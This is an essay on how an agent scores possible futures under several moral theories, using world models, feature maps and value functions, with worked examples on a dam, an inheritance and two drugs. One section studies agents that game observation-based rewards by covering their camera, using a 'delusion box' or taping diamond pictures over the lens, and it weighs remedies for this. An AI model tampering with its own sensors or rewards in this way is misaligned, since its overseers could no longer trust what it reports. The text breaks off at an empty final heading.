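# World Models and Moral Features: What It Takes to Score Possible Futures Under a Value Function

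## What does it take to score a possible future?

To judge an action by its results, an agent (a person, an institution or a computer program) has to predict what may follow from it and decide how good or bad each possible result would be. Prediction mostly belongs to statistics and machine learning, where the part of the agent that predicts is called a world model. Moral philosophy studies what makes a result good or bad, and its theories disagree. A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing, while other theories give extra weight to harms, or take into account whether somebody broke a promise or drove people from their homes. An agent that is unsure which theory is right therefore has to evaluate the same future under each one, and its world model has to contain the facts those evaluations require.

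### The parts and the formula

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that researchers apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and models of how a system changes over time. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A narrower definition is enough for scoring futures. In this sense, a world model is anything that takes an action or plan and returns the probabilities of what happens next, and therefore of whole futures.

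In Zhu's framework, the world is in some state at each moment, and the agent receives an observation that may show only part of that state, then acts. The model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. Multiplying these probabilities along a chain of states gives the probability of one complete course of events. That course of events, including the agent's actions, is called a trajectory, or a future.

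A feature map, written $\phi$, takes a trajectory $\tau$ and returns its moral features: the properties on which at least one moral theory's evaluation depends, such as each person's wellbeing. A value function $V_i$ takes those features and returns a number according to theory $i$. The score of action $a$ under theory $i$ is then

$$S_i(a) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid a)\, V_i(\phi(\tau))$$

The score of action $a$ under theory $i$ is the sum, over all possible futures, of each future's probability if the agent does $a$ times the value that theory $i$ assigns to that future's features. On the right-hand side, only $V$ carries the subscript $i$. The theories share the predictions and the feature map, so $\phi$ has to return enough information to evaluate a future under any of them. The formula does not include the agent's credence in a theory, meaning the probability the agent gives to that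 theory being correct. The agent uses credences later, when it combines the scores, for instance by weighting each theory's verdict by its credence in that theory, as in the rule that *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* takes from the philosopher William MacAskill.

Averaging by probability is the standard way to handle uncertainty, but it is an assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists several worries about it in ethics: even ordinary choices have effects too complex to trace, tiny probabilities of astronomically good or bad outcomes may get implausible weight, and absolute moral constraints are hard to fit into an average. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, write several moral theories as different ways of evaluating the same trajectory. Act utilitarianism sums welfare over time,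 contractualism scores the trajectory by how the worst-off party fares, and rule-based ethics assigns minus infinity to any plan that breaks a rule. Their model assumes the agent knows how the world will respond. If the agent is uncertain and averages over possible futures, even a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a rule makes the whole score minus infinity, which would leave almost every real action tied for last. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that utility functions can express the preferences that rules define and can also settle conflicts between rules. That seems right for rules whose violation carries a finite penalty, but it is less obvious for rules that are supposed to be absolute.

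There is also a clash of vocabulary to clear up. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, "value function" means something else. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the expected return from a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, that is, the discounted rewards an agent will collect on average if it starts in $s$ and keeps choosing actions by $\pi$:

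$$V_{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) contrasts a trajectory, which is one possible outcome, with a value function in reinforcement learning, which averages over the outcomes that may follow. Here, "RL value function" refers to the latter. $V_i$ scores a single complete future, so its counterpart in reinforcement learning is the return. The counterpart of the score $S_i(a)$ is the "Q-value", the expected return with the first action fixed. The match between $V_i$ and the return is loose because a return is a sum of rewards collected step by step, while a moral value function may depend on how distant steps relate, as when someone makes a promise in one year and breaks it in another.

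### A dam, scored three ways

Suppose an authority is deciding whether to build a dam. With probability 0.9 the dam holds: 1,000 people gain 2 units of wellbeing each, and 100 people whom the authority moves out by force lose 5 each. With probability 0.1 the dam fails. The 100 still lose 5 each, nobody gains, and 10 others die, losing 50 each. Not building changes nothing and scores 0. (Whether wellbeing really comes in units that anyone can add across people is a further question. The example assumes it does.)

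| Value function | Dam holds (0.9) | Dam fails (0.1) | Score of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 | −500 − 500 = −1,000 | 1,250 |
| Losses count three times as much as gains | 2,000 − 1,500 = 500 | −1,500 − 1,500 = −3,000 | 150 |
| Only forced removals count, −1 each | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Every row uses the same predictions. Building scores well above not building on total wellbeing, and slightly above it when losses count triple. It does not score higher when only removals count.

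Suppose the world model outputs only the total wellbeing of each future (1,500 if the dam holds, −1,000 if it fails). That is enough to compute the score of 1,250, but not the other two. A solar farm that gives 750 people 2 units each and hurts nobody also has a total of 1,500. The loss-weighted function should return 1,500 for the solar farm and 500 for the dam that holds, and the removals function should return 0 for the solar farm and −100 for the dam. No value function can separate the two futures from their totals alone, because a function has one output for each input and the input is 1,500 in both cases.

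A list of each person's gain or loss would be enough to compute the loss-weighted score, but not the removals score. If 100 people lose 5 units each, the list is the same whether soldiers evicted them or the local factory closed.

Averaging too early also destroys information. Suppose the 10 people who die if the dam fails are among the 1,000 who gain if it holds. Scoring each future with losses tripled, and then averaging, still gives 150 for building. But if a model first averages each person's prospects and passes on only those averages, each of the 10 has an expected change of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.2, each of the other 990 has an expected gain of 1.8, and each of the 100 loses 5 for certain. Tripling the losses at this point gives 1,782 − 96 − 1,500 = 186. That might be the right score under a theory about people's prospects, but under a theory about what actually happens to people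 the right score is 150, which the formula gives because it applies $V_i$ to whole futures and averages afterwards.

### Scoring the world and not the camera

The problem of scoring futures under an uncertain value function has a fairly clear starting point in the AI literature. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that reinforcement learning can only yield agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not a goal that people share. The proposed alternative was a "value learner". Such an agent has no fixed utility function. It has a pool of candidates, plus an account of what counts as evidence for one or another. As LessWrong's *Value Learning* recounts, the agent assigns each candidate $U$ a probability given an interaction history $h$, the full record of its actions and observations. It can then value that history at the weighted average

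$$\sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

and choose the action whose possible histories have the highest expected value. The post *value learners and wireheading*, which works through the rule with a sandwich-delivering drone, brings out a subtlety: the drone has to judge an action by the utility function it will have afterwards, not by the one it has now.

This is close to the scoring formula, with two differences. First, Dewey's learner immediately combines the candidates' scores into one number, whereas a morally uncertain agent may want to see 1,250, 150 and −100 separately before deciding how to handle the disagreement. Second, Dewey's candidates take actions and observations as input, not the state of the world.

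Suppose an agent watches the valley through a camera and loses one point for each forced removal in the picture. If it covers the lens, the picture shows no removals and the agent loses no points. An agent that maximizes a score computed from the picture therefore has a reason to block the camera.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, treated this failure formally in the same year. It imagines a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do so at the latest once its probability that the box exists passes $1/(2-\bar{r})$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If that reward is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the box too. Only the knowledge-seeking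 agent does not use it consistently, because inputs it has written itself teach it nothing about the outside world. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these are arguments more than finished proofs, but the basic point needs little formalism.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, answered with a calculation in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from what happens inside the model. Many internal histories $z$ may be compatible with one interaction history $h$, so the utility of $h$ is an average over them, where $q$ is the learned model:

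$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Hibbard gives the example of a pet owner who can't see or hear their dogs. The owner relies only on a mental model to believe that the dogs are resting in the kitchen and to judge them reasonably happy.

The paper supports this with two small worked examples. In one, the environment has three on-off variables. The agent's sensors show two of them, and the agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the third, which stays hidden. The agent can also overwrite its sensor readings, but Hibbard proves that it will not. Overwriting would cut it off from the two visible variables and worsen its guesses about the hidden one, and its own model predicts this. In the other example, an agent that keeps watching averages 0.875 per step over the long run, against 0.5 for one that fakes its readings. The agent doesn't tamper with its sensors because it needs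 information to choose well. Hibbard concedes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would place no further value on looking. The paper also admits that the two examples are not a general theorem.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) restates the proposal as "belief-based rewards" and works out what it depends on. Its test case is a grid in which an agent gathers diamonds and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. A reward based on the latest image encourages taping, but one based on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are need not, provided that the reward function interprets the belief correctly and observations at least sometimes reveal the relevant facts. Interpretation can fail because models may encode the same belief differently. If one model encodes 90% confidence in the first of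 two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another encodes it as (0.1, 0.9), a reward function built for one encoding would encourage the opposite behavior under the other.

The same paper concedes that a function of the complete history could in principle do the same job, since a belief cannot contain more information than the history behind it. The complete history includes the act of taping. Scoring the current picture fails, but Dewey's candidates can avoid this mistake because they range over entire histories. Scoring the modeled world has a practical advantage, because the model has already turned a long record into claims about diamonds, or about people in a valley.

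World states alone are not quite enough, though. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, sorts utility functions by whether they score environment states, observations, actions or the agent's internal states. It classes a utilitarian with deontological side constraints as scoring both states and actions. The removals function belongs in that mixed class if it penalizes the authority's act of removal itself. So a trajectory has to record who did what, as well as how everyone ended up.

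A drawback of Hibbard's approach is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function has to begin as a description of things the designer hopes the model will contain. A designer who wants a score of 1 when "John Smith is healthy" needs the learned model to have structures that correspond to John Smith and to his health. The model may have neither, and even if it has both, finding them is a hard problem.

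### Where a score can go wrong

An error in the prediction, the feature map or the value function can make a score wrong, and the dam example shows how differently these errors behave.

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on the value function that will use it. If the true probability of failure is 0.2 and not 0.1, the total-wellbeing score falls from 1,250 to 1,000, which does not change the decision. The loss-weighted score falls from 150 to −200, which reverses the decision, since the break-even point is a failure probability of one in seven. The removals score does not change. A bad enough model also makes good values useless. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the case of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

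Next, suppose the forecast is perfect but the feature map counts only registered residents, and the 100 people in the valley never registered. The predicted futures include the evictions with the right probabilities, but the feature map leaves them out. Total wellbeing is now 1,750, the loss-weighted score is 1,650, and the removals score is 0, the same as for not building.

Improving the other two parts cannot correct an error in the value function. The removals function returns −100 whether the dam holds or fails, so the ten deaths do not affect the score. If those deaths matter under the correct theory, the score will be wrong even with a better flood model.

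Some errors come from what the model can tell apart, which falls between prediction and the feature map. Kanwal and colleagues built an example in which the welfare function is correct by construction but the moderator still makes the wrong choice. The moderator oversees five users of an online platform: two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Looking two steps ahead, the wider sanction seems better, at −0.088 against −0.297 for the narrower one. But resentment fades slowly, and over an unlimited horizon the wider sanction is worse, at −0.955 against −0.634. A coarse model also leads to this mistake. If it groups the connector with the extremists, the moderator has to treat all three alike and can't sanction the extremists alone.

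Lumping can also corrupt the scores themselves. Suppose the authority's model treats the 1,000 who gain and the 100 it evicts as one community with a single level of wellbeing. When the dam holds, the community in the model is 1,500 units better off and has no losers, so the loss-weighted score of building rises from 150 to 1,050. The total-wellbeing score stays at 1,250, so checking the model against that score alone would not reveal the error.

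## Which facts about a future do different moral theories need?

A model that treats a whole valley as one community can get the total-wellbeing score right and the loss-weighted score badly wrong. Whether a model can safely omit a detail therefore depends on which moral theories will be used to score its predictions. Philosophers have written at length about what matters under each theory, though seldom with a predictive model in mind.

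### What matters, and how it weighs

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) describe a moral theory by two parameters: which properties of the options matter in a given context, and how sets of those properties weigh against each other. They prove that a very large class of theories can be described this way, including many that do not judge acts by their consequences.

Let $K$ be a context of choice and $[K]$ the set of options available in it. $N(x,K)$ is the set of relevant properties that option $x$ has in $K$, and the sign $\trianglerighteq$ means "weighs at least as much as". The permissible options are

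$$R(K)=\{x\in[K] : N(x,K)\trianglerighteq N(y,K)\ \text{for all } y\in[K]\}$$

An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every available option. For a utilitarian, the relevant properties all have the form "the total welfare is 15", and higher totals outweigh lower ones. For someone who wants to minimize violations of rights, each violation is a relevant property, and a smaller set of violations outweighs a larger one. Under a stricter version, only an option with no violations is permissible, so when every option involves a violation, none is permissible.

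The size of the class depends on which properties the format admits. If it admits properties such as "being option $x$ in context $K$", every conceivable pattern of verdicts fits, but the representation is just a list of the verdicts. Dietrich and List conclude that the exercise is useful only after someone has decided which properties are candidates. For an agent that scores futures, the world model limits the candidates, because a value function can't use a property that the model can't express.

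Dietrich and List sort properties by what they depend on. An option property, such as a dish being vegetarian, depends only on the option. A context property, such as the menu having two or more dishes, depends only on the situation. A relational property depends on both, since the same pasta may be the highest-calorie dish on one menu but not on another.

Relational properties can make it impossible to rank options in a single order that holds whatever else is available. Dietrich and List illustrate this with a case they credit to the economist Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). At a dinner party, it is greedy to take the biggest slice of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small slice, a polite guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big slice is gone, the medium slice is the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one. No single ranking of the slices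 gives both verdicts, because medium and small have to tie when there are three slices, but small has to rank above medium when there are two. Adding the relational property "biggest on offer" accounts for both verdicts, since the guest may take any slice that lacks it.

The feature map in the scoring formula takes one trajectory as its input, and that may be too little. For the cake it is probably enough, since a record that begins with the plate shows which slices the guest could have taken. But consider what Dietrich and List call satisficing utilitarianism, which permits an option if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. A plan with a total of 80 is permissible if the best alternative would give 100, and impermissible if it would give 120. No record of what the agent did and what followed contains the alternative's total. The agent has to run its world model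 on the other actions too and pass the results to the feature map. (Theories that define harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened need something similar.)

Other relational properties depend on who is choosing. In a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine of them if a passer-by, Jim, kills one. Dietrich and List describe each option by the number of deaths and the identity of the killer. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim ought to accept. If the overriding property is "the chooser kills somebody", Jim ought to refuse. The future in which the captain kills ten has this property when the captain is choosing, but not when Jim is. The feature map therefore needs the identity of the chooser as an input, in addition to a list of who killed whom.

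The properties that matter may even change from one context to another. Dietrich and List prove that any theory that fits their format has a version with a constant list of relevant properties and exactly the same verdicts, though that list may need more relational properties. Under ethical egoism, for example, Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Ben's matters when Ben chooses, so the constant version replaces both with "the chooser's welfare". The result suggests that one feature map could work in all contexts, but it leaves open which properties belong on the list.

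### The facts behind each theory

Utilitarianism needs unusually few facts. The encyclopedia article *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)* says Sen divides the theory into act consequentialism (an act is as good as the state of affairs it leads to), welfarism (a state of affairs is as good as the utilities in it) and sum-ranking (only the total of those utilities matters). Sum-ranking excludes facts about who is badly off, welfarism excludes violations of rights, and act consequentialism excludes the value of the act itself and the motive behind it. Anyone who rejects one of these claims may need the facts it excludes.

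| Theory | What the model has to represent | Two futures that a poorer record would confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How good or bad the experiences of every sentient being are, and how long they last | Two farms produce the same eggs, but on one of them the hens are in pain |
| Preference satisfaction | What each individual wants, and whether it comes about | A novelist dies expecting her last book to appear. Her publisher prints it, or burns it |
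| Objective lists | Each person's share of goods such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy | Someone is equally content with real friends or with actors paid to pretend |
| Prioritarian and egalitarian views | Each person's level of wellbeing | A benefit of 3 units goes to somebody at level 1, or to somebody at level 49 |
| Population ethics | Who exists, whether each life is worth living, and which people exist in both futures | The next generation is equally large and happy, but consists of different people |
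| Rights and duties | Who did what to whom, consent, promises, entitlements, and who is choosing | A surgeon performs the same operation with the patient's consent, or without it |
| Virtue | Motives, character, and what the person understood | A donor makes the same gift out of kindness, or for publicity |

Even hedonism requires a lot of information about a future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism as the view that the intensities and durations of an outcome's pleasures and pains determine how good it is. No one can directly observe another being's pleasures and pains, so the model must include them as latent variables for every being that can feel. Preference theories also require facts that people may never become aware of, such as whether the novelist's book is published or burned when the novelist's experiences are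 the same either way.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) comes close to specifying what a model would need to represent for objective list theories. Hendrycks and Mazeika want AI models to represent purported goods including pleasure, autonomy, the exercise of reason, knowledge, friendship and love, and to distinguish subtly different levels of each. They also want models to represent special obligations, such as a parent's, and constraints on action. This is a research goal, not a description of an existing system, but it shows how many more features an objective list theory needs than a theory that counts only pleasure.

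Moral theories that are sensitive to distribution require facts about each person's level of utility. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) considers a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as another person, a "pleasure-wizard". Suppose the two divide 100 units of income, and that an income of $y$ gives a utility of $\sqrt{y}$ to the disabled person and $2\sqrt{y}$ to the pleasure-wizard. Total utility is highest when the disabled person gets 20 units and the pleasure-wizard gets 80, which leaves them with utilities of about 4.5 and 17.9. Making the worst-off person as well off as possible requires the reverse split, with 80 units for the disabled person and 20 for the pleasure-wizard, which gives each a utility of about 8.9.

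Sen describes leximin, a fuller version of the worst-off rule that breaks a tie between the worst-off people in two states by comparing the second worst-off, and so on upward. If wellbeing varies continuously, a single score per future can only approximate leximin. Prioritarians, who give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, also need levels of wellbeing. If a life at level $w$ counts for $\sqrt{w}$, raising somebody from 1 to 4 adds 1, while raising somebody from 49 to 52 adds about 0.2. The loss-weighted function in the dam example needed only changes in wellbeing.

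Population ethics also requires a zero level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Ten people at level 5 have a total of 50, which is more than the 40 of twenty people at level 2. If a model puts everybody three units too high, the totals become 80 and 100, and the order reverses. The same error would not change the ranking of populations of equal size. *Better than nothing* (Brown, 2023) examines definitions of a life's "valence", or whether it is good, bad or neutral. Definitions based on how the value of a life develops over time are viable only for a restricted range of lives, and Brown concludes that they are incompatible with some theories of wellbeing.

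If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for somebody, people's identities matter too. The model then has to represent whether a child born in one future is the same person as a child born in another, which requires comparing the two futures.

A theory that recognizes rights and duties can give different scores to two futures with the same distribution of welfare. One of Dietrich and List's examples is a theory that counts how many people get at least the welfare they are entitled to. If Ann and Ben each have a welfare level of 5, the count is two when both are entitled to 5, but one when Ann is entitled to 8 and Ben to 2.

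Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, argues that social welfare depends only on the welfare of individuals. On this view, a ban on torture is not a basic value, but it is worth keeping because observing it consistently serves welfare in the long run. If Ng is right, a perfect forecast of everyone's welfare would make separate features for rights redundant. If the forecast is poor, they might still be useful as proxies for welfare, which is how Ng defends using income equality as an indicator.

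Virtue theories need the facts that are furthest from anything a camera could record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) separates theories that assess choices from virtue theories, which assess what kind of person somebody is and should be. In the last row of the table, the donor's hand moves the same way in both futures, so the model needs the donor's reasons to tell the futures apart. Establishing someone's character probably also requires information about many of their acts.

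A world model needs many facts that are missing from the table. No moral theory mentions them, but they help predict the facts that do matter. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dietrich and List on reasons* gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is a reason to carry it, but the person ultimately cares about staying dry and warm. A scoring agent would use the rain to predict whether the person stays dry, and its feature map would record staying dry.

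### A test for feature maps

There is an exact condition for when a feature map $\phi$ keeps enough. Write $v_i(\tau)$ for the value that theory $i$ gives to the complete future $\tau$, with no detail left out. The map suffices for theory $i$ if, for any two futures $\tau$ and $\tau'$,

$$\phi(\tau)=\phi(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; v_i(\tau)=v_i(\tau')$$

A value function can score futures correctly from their features only if any two futures with the same features have the same value. The dam and the solar farm failed this condition when the model output only their totals, because their features were identical but their values differed. When the condition holds, a correct value function exists, because it can assign each combination of features the value that all futures with that combination share.

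When the map has to serve several theories, it may merge two futures only if they are equally good under all of them.

Suppose Ann and Ben share an inheritance. In future A, each ends up at wellbeing level 6. In B, Ann takes most of the inheritance and ends up at 10, while Ben ends up at 2. C is the same as B except that Ann had promised Ben half, and breaking the promise doesn't itself change anyone's wellbeing. In D, the inheritance is larger, and Ann ends up at 6 and Ben at 9.

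| Future | Ann, Ben | Total wellbeing | Level of the worst-off | Promises: −1 per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10, 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 10, 2, broken promise | 12 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 6, 9 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

A map that returns only the total is enough for the total view, but it does not separate A, B and C. Adding the worst-off person's level separates A from B and C, but not B from C. A map that returns the total and the number of broken promises separates C from A and B, but not A from B. One that returns the worst-off person's level and the number of broken promises does not separate A from D. Only a map that keeps the distinctions of all three theories separates all four futures. One such map lists Ann's level, Ben's level and the number of broken promises.

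That list contains more information than the three theories need. It would distinguish a future in which Ann has 10 and Ben has 2 from one in which Ann has 2 and Ben has 10, although which sibling has which amount doesn't affect the score under any of the theories. The smallest map that suffices returns only the three scores. It is no help in building anything, because someone would have to evaluate each future before describing it. It may also fail as soon as anyone revises one of the theories, while the longer list would still work under many revisions.

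The condition covers all futures the model might produce, so a set of features can meet it in a small sample and still fail overall. Without B in the table, the level of the worst-off would seem to be enough to recover the promise score, because a level of 2 would always go with a broken promise. Schwarz raises a similar problem for Dietrich and List's notion of a relevant property. If coffee comes in red cups and tea in blue ones, "served in a red cup" predicts a coffee drinker's choice perfectly, though the color is no reason for it. Only a case that breaks this pairing, such as tea in a red cup, would show that the drinker isn't choosing by color.

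### Why the order of events can matter

Whether an act is wrong can depend on the order of events as well as their number. If Ann promises Ben on Monday never to lend out the family car again and lends it on Tuesday, she breaks her promise. If she lends it on Monday and makes the promise on Tuesday, she does not. Both futures contain one promise and one loan, so a map that only counts promises and loans gives both the same output. Order also matters for consent, which a patient has to give before the operation. Similarly, if Ann promises on Monday but Ben releases her from the promise on Tuesday morning, lending the car that afternoon does not break it.

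A designer can deal with this by passing the whole sequence to the feature map, or by adding a variable to the state that lists the promises still in force. With that variable, the feature map can detect a breach from a single step. But adding a variable works only for the parts of the past that the designer knew would matter.

Order may also matter to how well a life goes. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman doubts that the value of a life is the sum of the wellbeing at each of its moments. He compares a life that starts in deprivation and ends in contentment with one that runs the other way. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, states the hypothesis roughly as the claim that a life is better if momentary wellbeing slopes upward than if it slopes downward. Take a life with levels 2, 4, 6 and 8 in successive periods, and another with 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both add up to 20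 and include one period at each level, so the feature map has to keep the sequence to tell them apart.

Velleman gives a further example, quoted in lecture notes from MIT, of two lives that even the sequence of good and bad years cannot distinguish. Each contains ten years of marital strife followed by contentment, but in one the person regards the bad years as a dead loss, and in the other as the foundation of the later happiness. The bad years are just as bad in both, so a graph of wellbeing over time would look the same. The lives differ in how the later years relate to the earlier ones, and a feature map could capture this only from a model that represents what people learn from their past and how they think about it.

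Philosophers disagree about whether the order of good and bad moments affects how well a life goes. Those who think lifetime wellbeing is just the sum of wellbeing at each moment don't need to know the order, at least for measuring wellbeing. An agent that gives any credence to the view that order matters needs a map that also records the order, because the order can't be recovered from the sum.

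### Turning duties into outcomes

Duties concern what people do, and a trajectory includes the agent's actions, so a method that scores futures can give one a lower score because someone breaches a duty in it. Some philosophers "consequentialize" moral theories in a similar way: they keep a theory's verdicts about which acts are right but derive them from a ranking of outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, it is now standard to count as part of an act's outcome everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. If Abe breaks a promise, the outcome includes a broken promise and can be ranked lower for that reason.

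Penalizing broken promises is not enough to match common opinion, however. Most people think it would be wrong for Abe to break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if every breach lowers a future's score by 1, Abe ought to break the promise, because one breach scores −1 and two score −2. The usual solution is to let the ranking depend on who is evaluating. If Abe's own breach lowers the score by 3 in Abe's ranking, keeping the promise scores higher, at −2 against −3. A bystander may still prefer the single breach. Abe and the bystander can agree on every fact about a future and still score it differently, so a program that advises Abe would have to use Abe's weights.

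There is also a general recipe, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, which ranks the outcome of each act that the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative that the theory forbids. If the theory holds that some acts are morally better than others, the recipe ranks their outcomes in the same order and by the same degree. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes for the purely practical purpose of applying decision theory to duties when information is imperfect. That is very close to the purpose of a scoring formula, and it does not require believing that duties derive from the value of outcomes.

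The recipe gives numbers only if the original theory specifies how much better one outcome is than another. A ranking of three outcomes is consistent with both the values 10, 1 and 0 and the values 10, 9 and 0. An even chance of the best or worst outcome averages 5, so it is better than getting the middle outcome for certain under the first set of values and worse under the second. Many theories of duty specify what is forbidden but not how much worse one violation is than another, so whoever writes the value function has to supply those differences.

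The recipe can't reproduce some verdicts. The philosopher Campbell Brown points to dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. One reply is to allow a circular ranking, in which each option's outcome ranks below another's. An agent that scores outcomes with numbers can't do this, because some option always has the highest score or ties for it. The agent has to do something anyway, so this may not make its choice much worse, but the scores alone won't show that every option was wrong.

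Circles that come from comparisons are easier to handle. Suppose it seems right to save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment before curing one young person of a terminal illness, and to save several billion from a very slight impairment before saving the 10,000, but also to cure the one before helping the billions. Dietrich and List, adapting a case in the style of the philosopher Larry Temkin, assign total welfares of 10,000 to treating the considerable impairment, 5,000 to the terminal illness and 15,000 to the slight impairment. They then add a relational property, "disrespectful", for an option that leaves somebody with a much greater harm than the alternative would leave anyone. Helping the billions has this property only when the agent could have saved the terminal patient instead. With this property included, a single consistent ranking gives all three verdicts.

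Sen's cake example can be handled similarly if "a medium slice" and "a medium slice when it is the biggest on offer" count as different outcomes. Dietrich and List show that if each option's description includes its entire context, so that no option occurs twice, a ranking can reproduce any pattern of verdicts, and therefore those of any moral theory. But such a ranking only lists the verdicts and gives no guidance in a new case.

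Two further objections concern what is lost even when the rewriting seems to succeed. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) considers the reply that killing one person to save five does not bring about the best outcome, because killing is worse than letting die. Muñoz argues that this reply undercuts the appeal of consequentialism, which comes from a view of action on which killing and letting die do not differ. This is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to believe the rewritten theory than for someone who only wants its verdicts.

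The philosopher Paul Hurley disputes the claim, typical among consequentializers, that every plausible theory can take the new form. He argues that even Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics can't, partly because the ranking may leave out features that bear on whether an act is right. This objection weighs less against the scoring formula than against consequentialism, because the formula doesn't require the rewritten theory to count as consequentialist. A designer can add motives and reasons to the feature map if the world model represents them.

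## Can a fixed list of facts about what happens capture what matters?

A feature map takes a record of a future and lists the facts in it that matter morally. This works only if the record contains those facts and they affect the score in a pattern that a value function can use. Both assumptions have critics. Whether a doctor harmed a patient seems to depend on how the patient would have fared otherwise, which is not part of what happened. Moral particularists hold that a fact that counts in favor of one act may count against another, so a list of facts with fixed weights will eventually produce a wrong score.

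### Two drugs with the same results

Of 100 patients with a certain disease, 50 would recover without treatment and 50 would die. Drug A saves 30 of the 50 who would have died and hurts nobody. Drug B saves all 50 of them but kills 20 of the patients who would have recovered.

| | Recoveries among the 50 who would have died | Recoveries among the 50 who would have lived | Total recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
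| No drug | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Drug A | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Drug B | 50 | 30 | 80 |

A world model that forecasts recoveries perfectly returns 80 for either drug, so a value function that uses only its forecasts must score the drugs equally. Most doctors would still prefer one. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) discuss a similar pair of treatments in *Counterfactual harm* and observe that doctors systematically favor the one that never harms a patient.

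Running the model on the option of giving no drug doesn't help. It returns 50 recoveries, so each drug adds 30. What is missing is a comparison for each patient: would the people who died after taking the drug have lived without it? For drug A the answer is no in all 20 cases, and for drug B it is yes in all 20. (The dam example avoided this problem because not building changed nothing, which made each person's loss obvious.)

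This comparison is the core of the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which Richens and colleagues describe as the most widely accepted definition. An act harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. To compute this they use a structural causal model, in which a fixed function determines each variable from its direct causes and a hidden random factor. In their example the hidden factors are three traits of the patient: whether the patient would recover untreated, whether the patient is resistant to the first treatment, and whether the patient is allergic to the second. To find out what would have happened to a patient, one infers the patient's likely traits from what did happen, changes the treatment in the model while leaving the traits alone, and works out the new outcome. The harm is then

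$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the actual outcome and $U$ the patient's utility. The action is compared with a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no drug, which might have led to outcome $y^*$. Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses count. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for drug A and 0.2 for drug B. The second treatment in the paper has an expected harm of 0.1. It also kills 20 patients in 100, but the allergy is independent of whether the patient would have recovered, so only half of those who die would otherwise have lived.

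Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. This gain is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for drug A and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for drug B. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any harm in return for an equal benefit. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting the harm again with a weight $\lambda$, so that the agent maximizes $U-\lambda h$. With $\lambda=0.5$, drug A scores 0.8 and drug B scores 0.7.

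Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, however risk-averse it is. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it, because its objective penalizes ordinary market swings as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that penalizes harm, measured against leaving Alice's investment alone, never cancels, and it makes the trade once its aversion to harm is high enough.

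### Scores that use only outcomes

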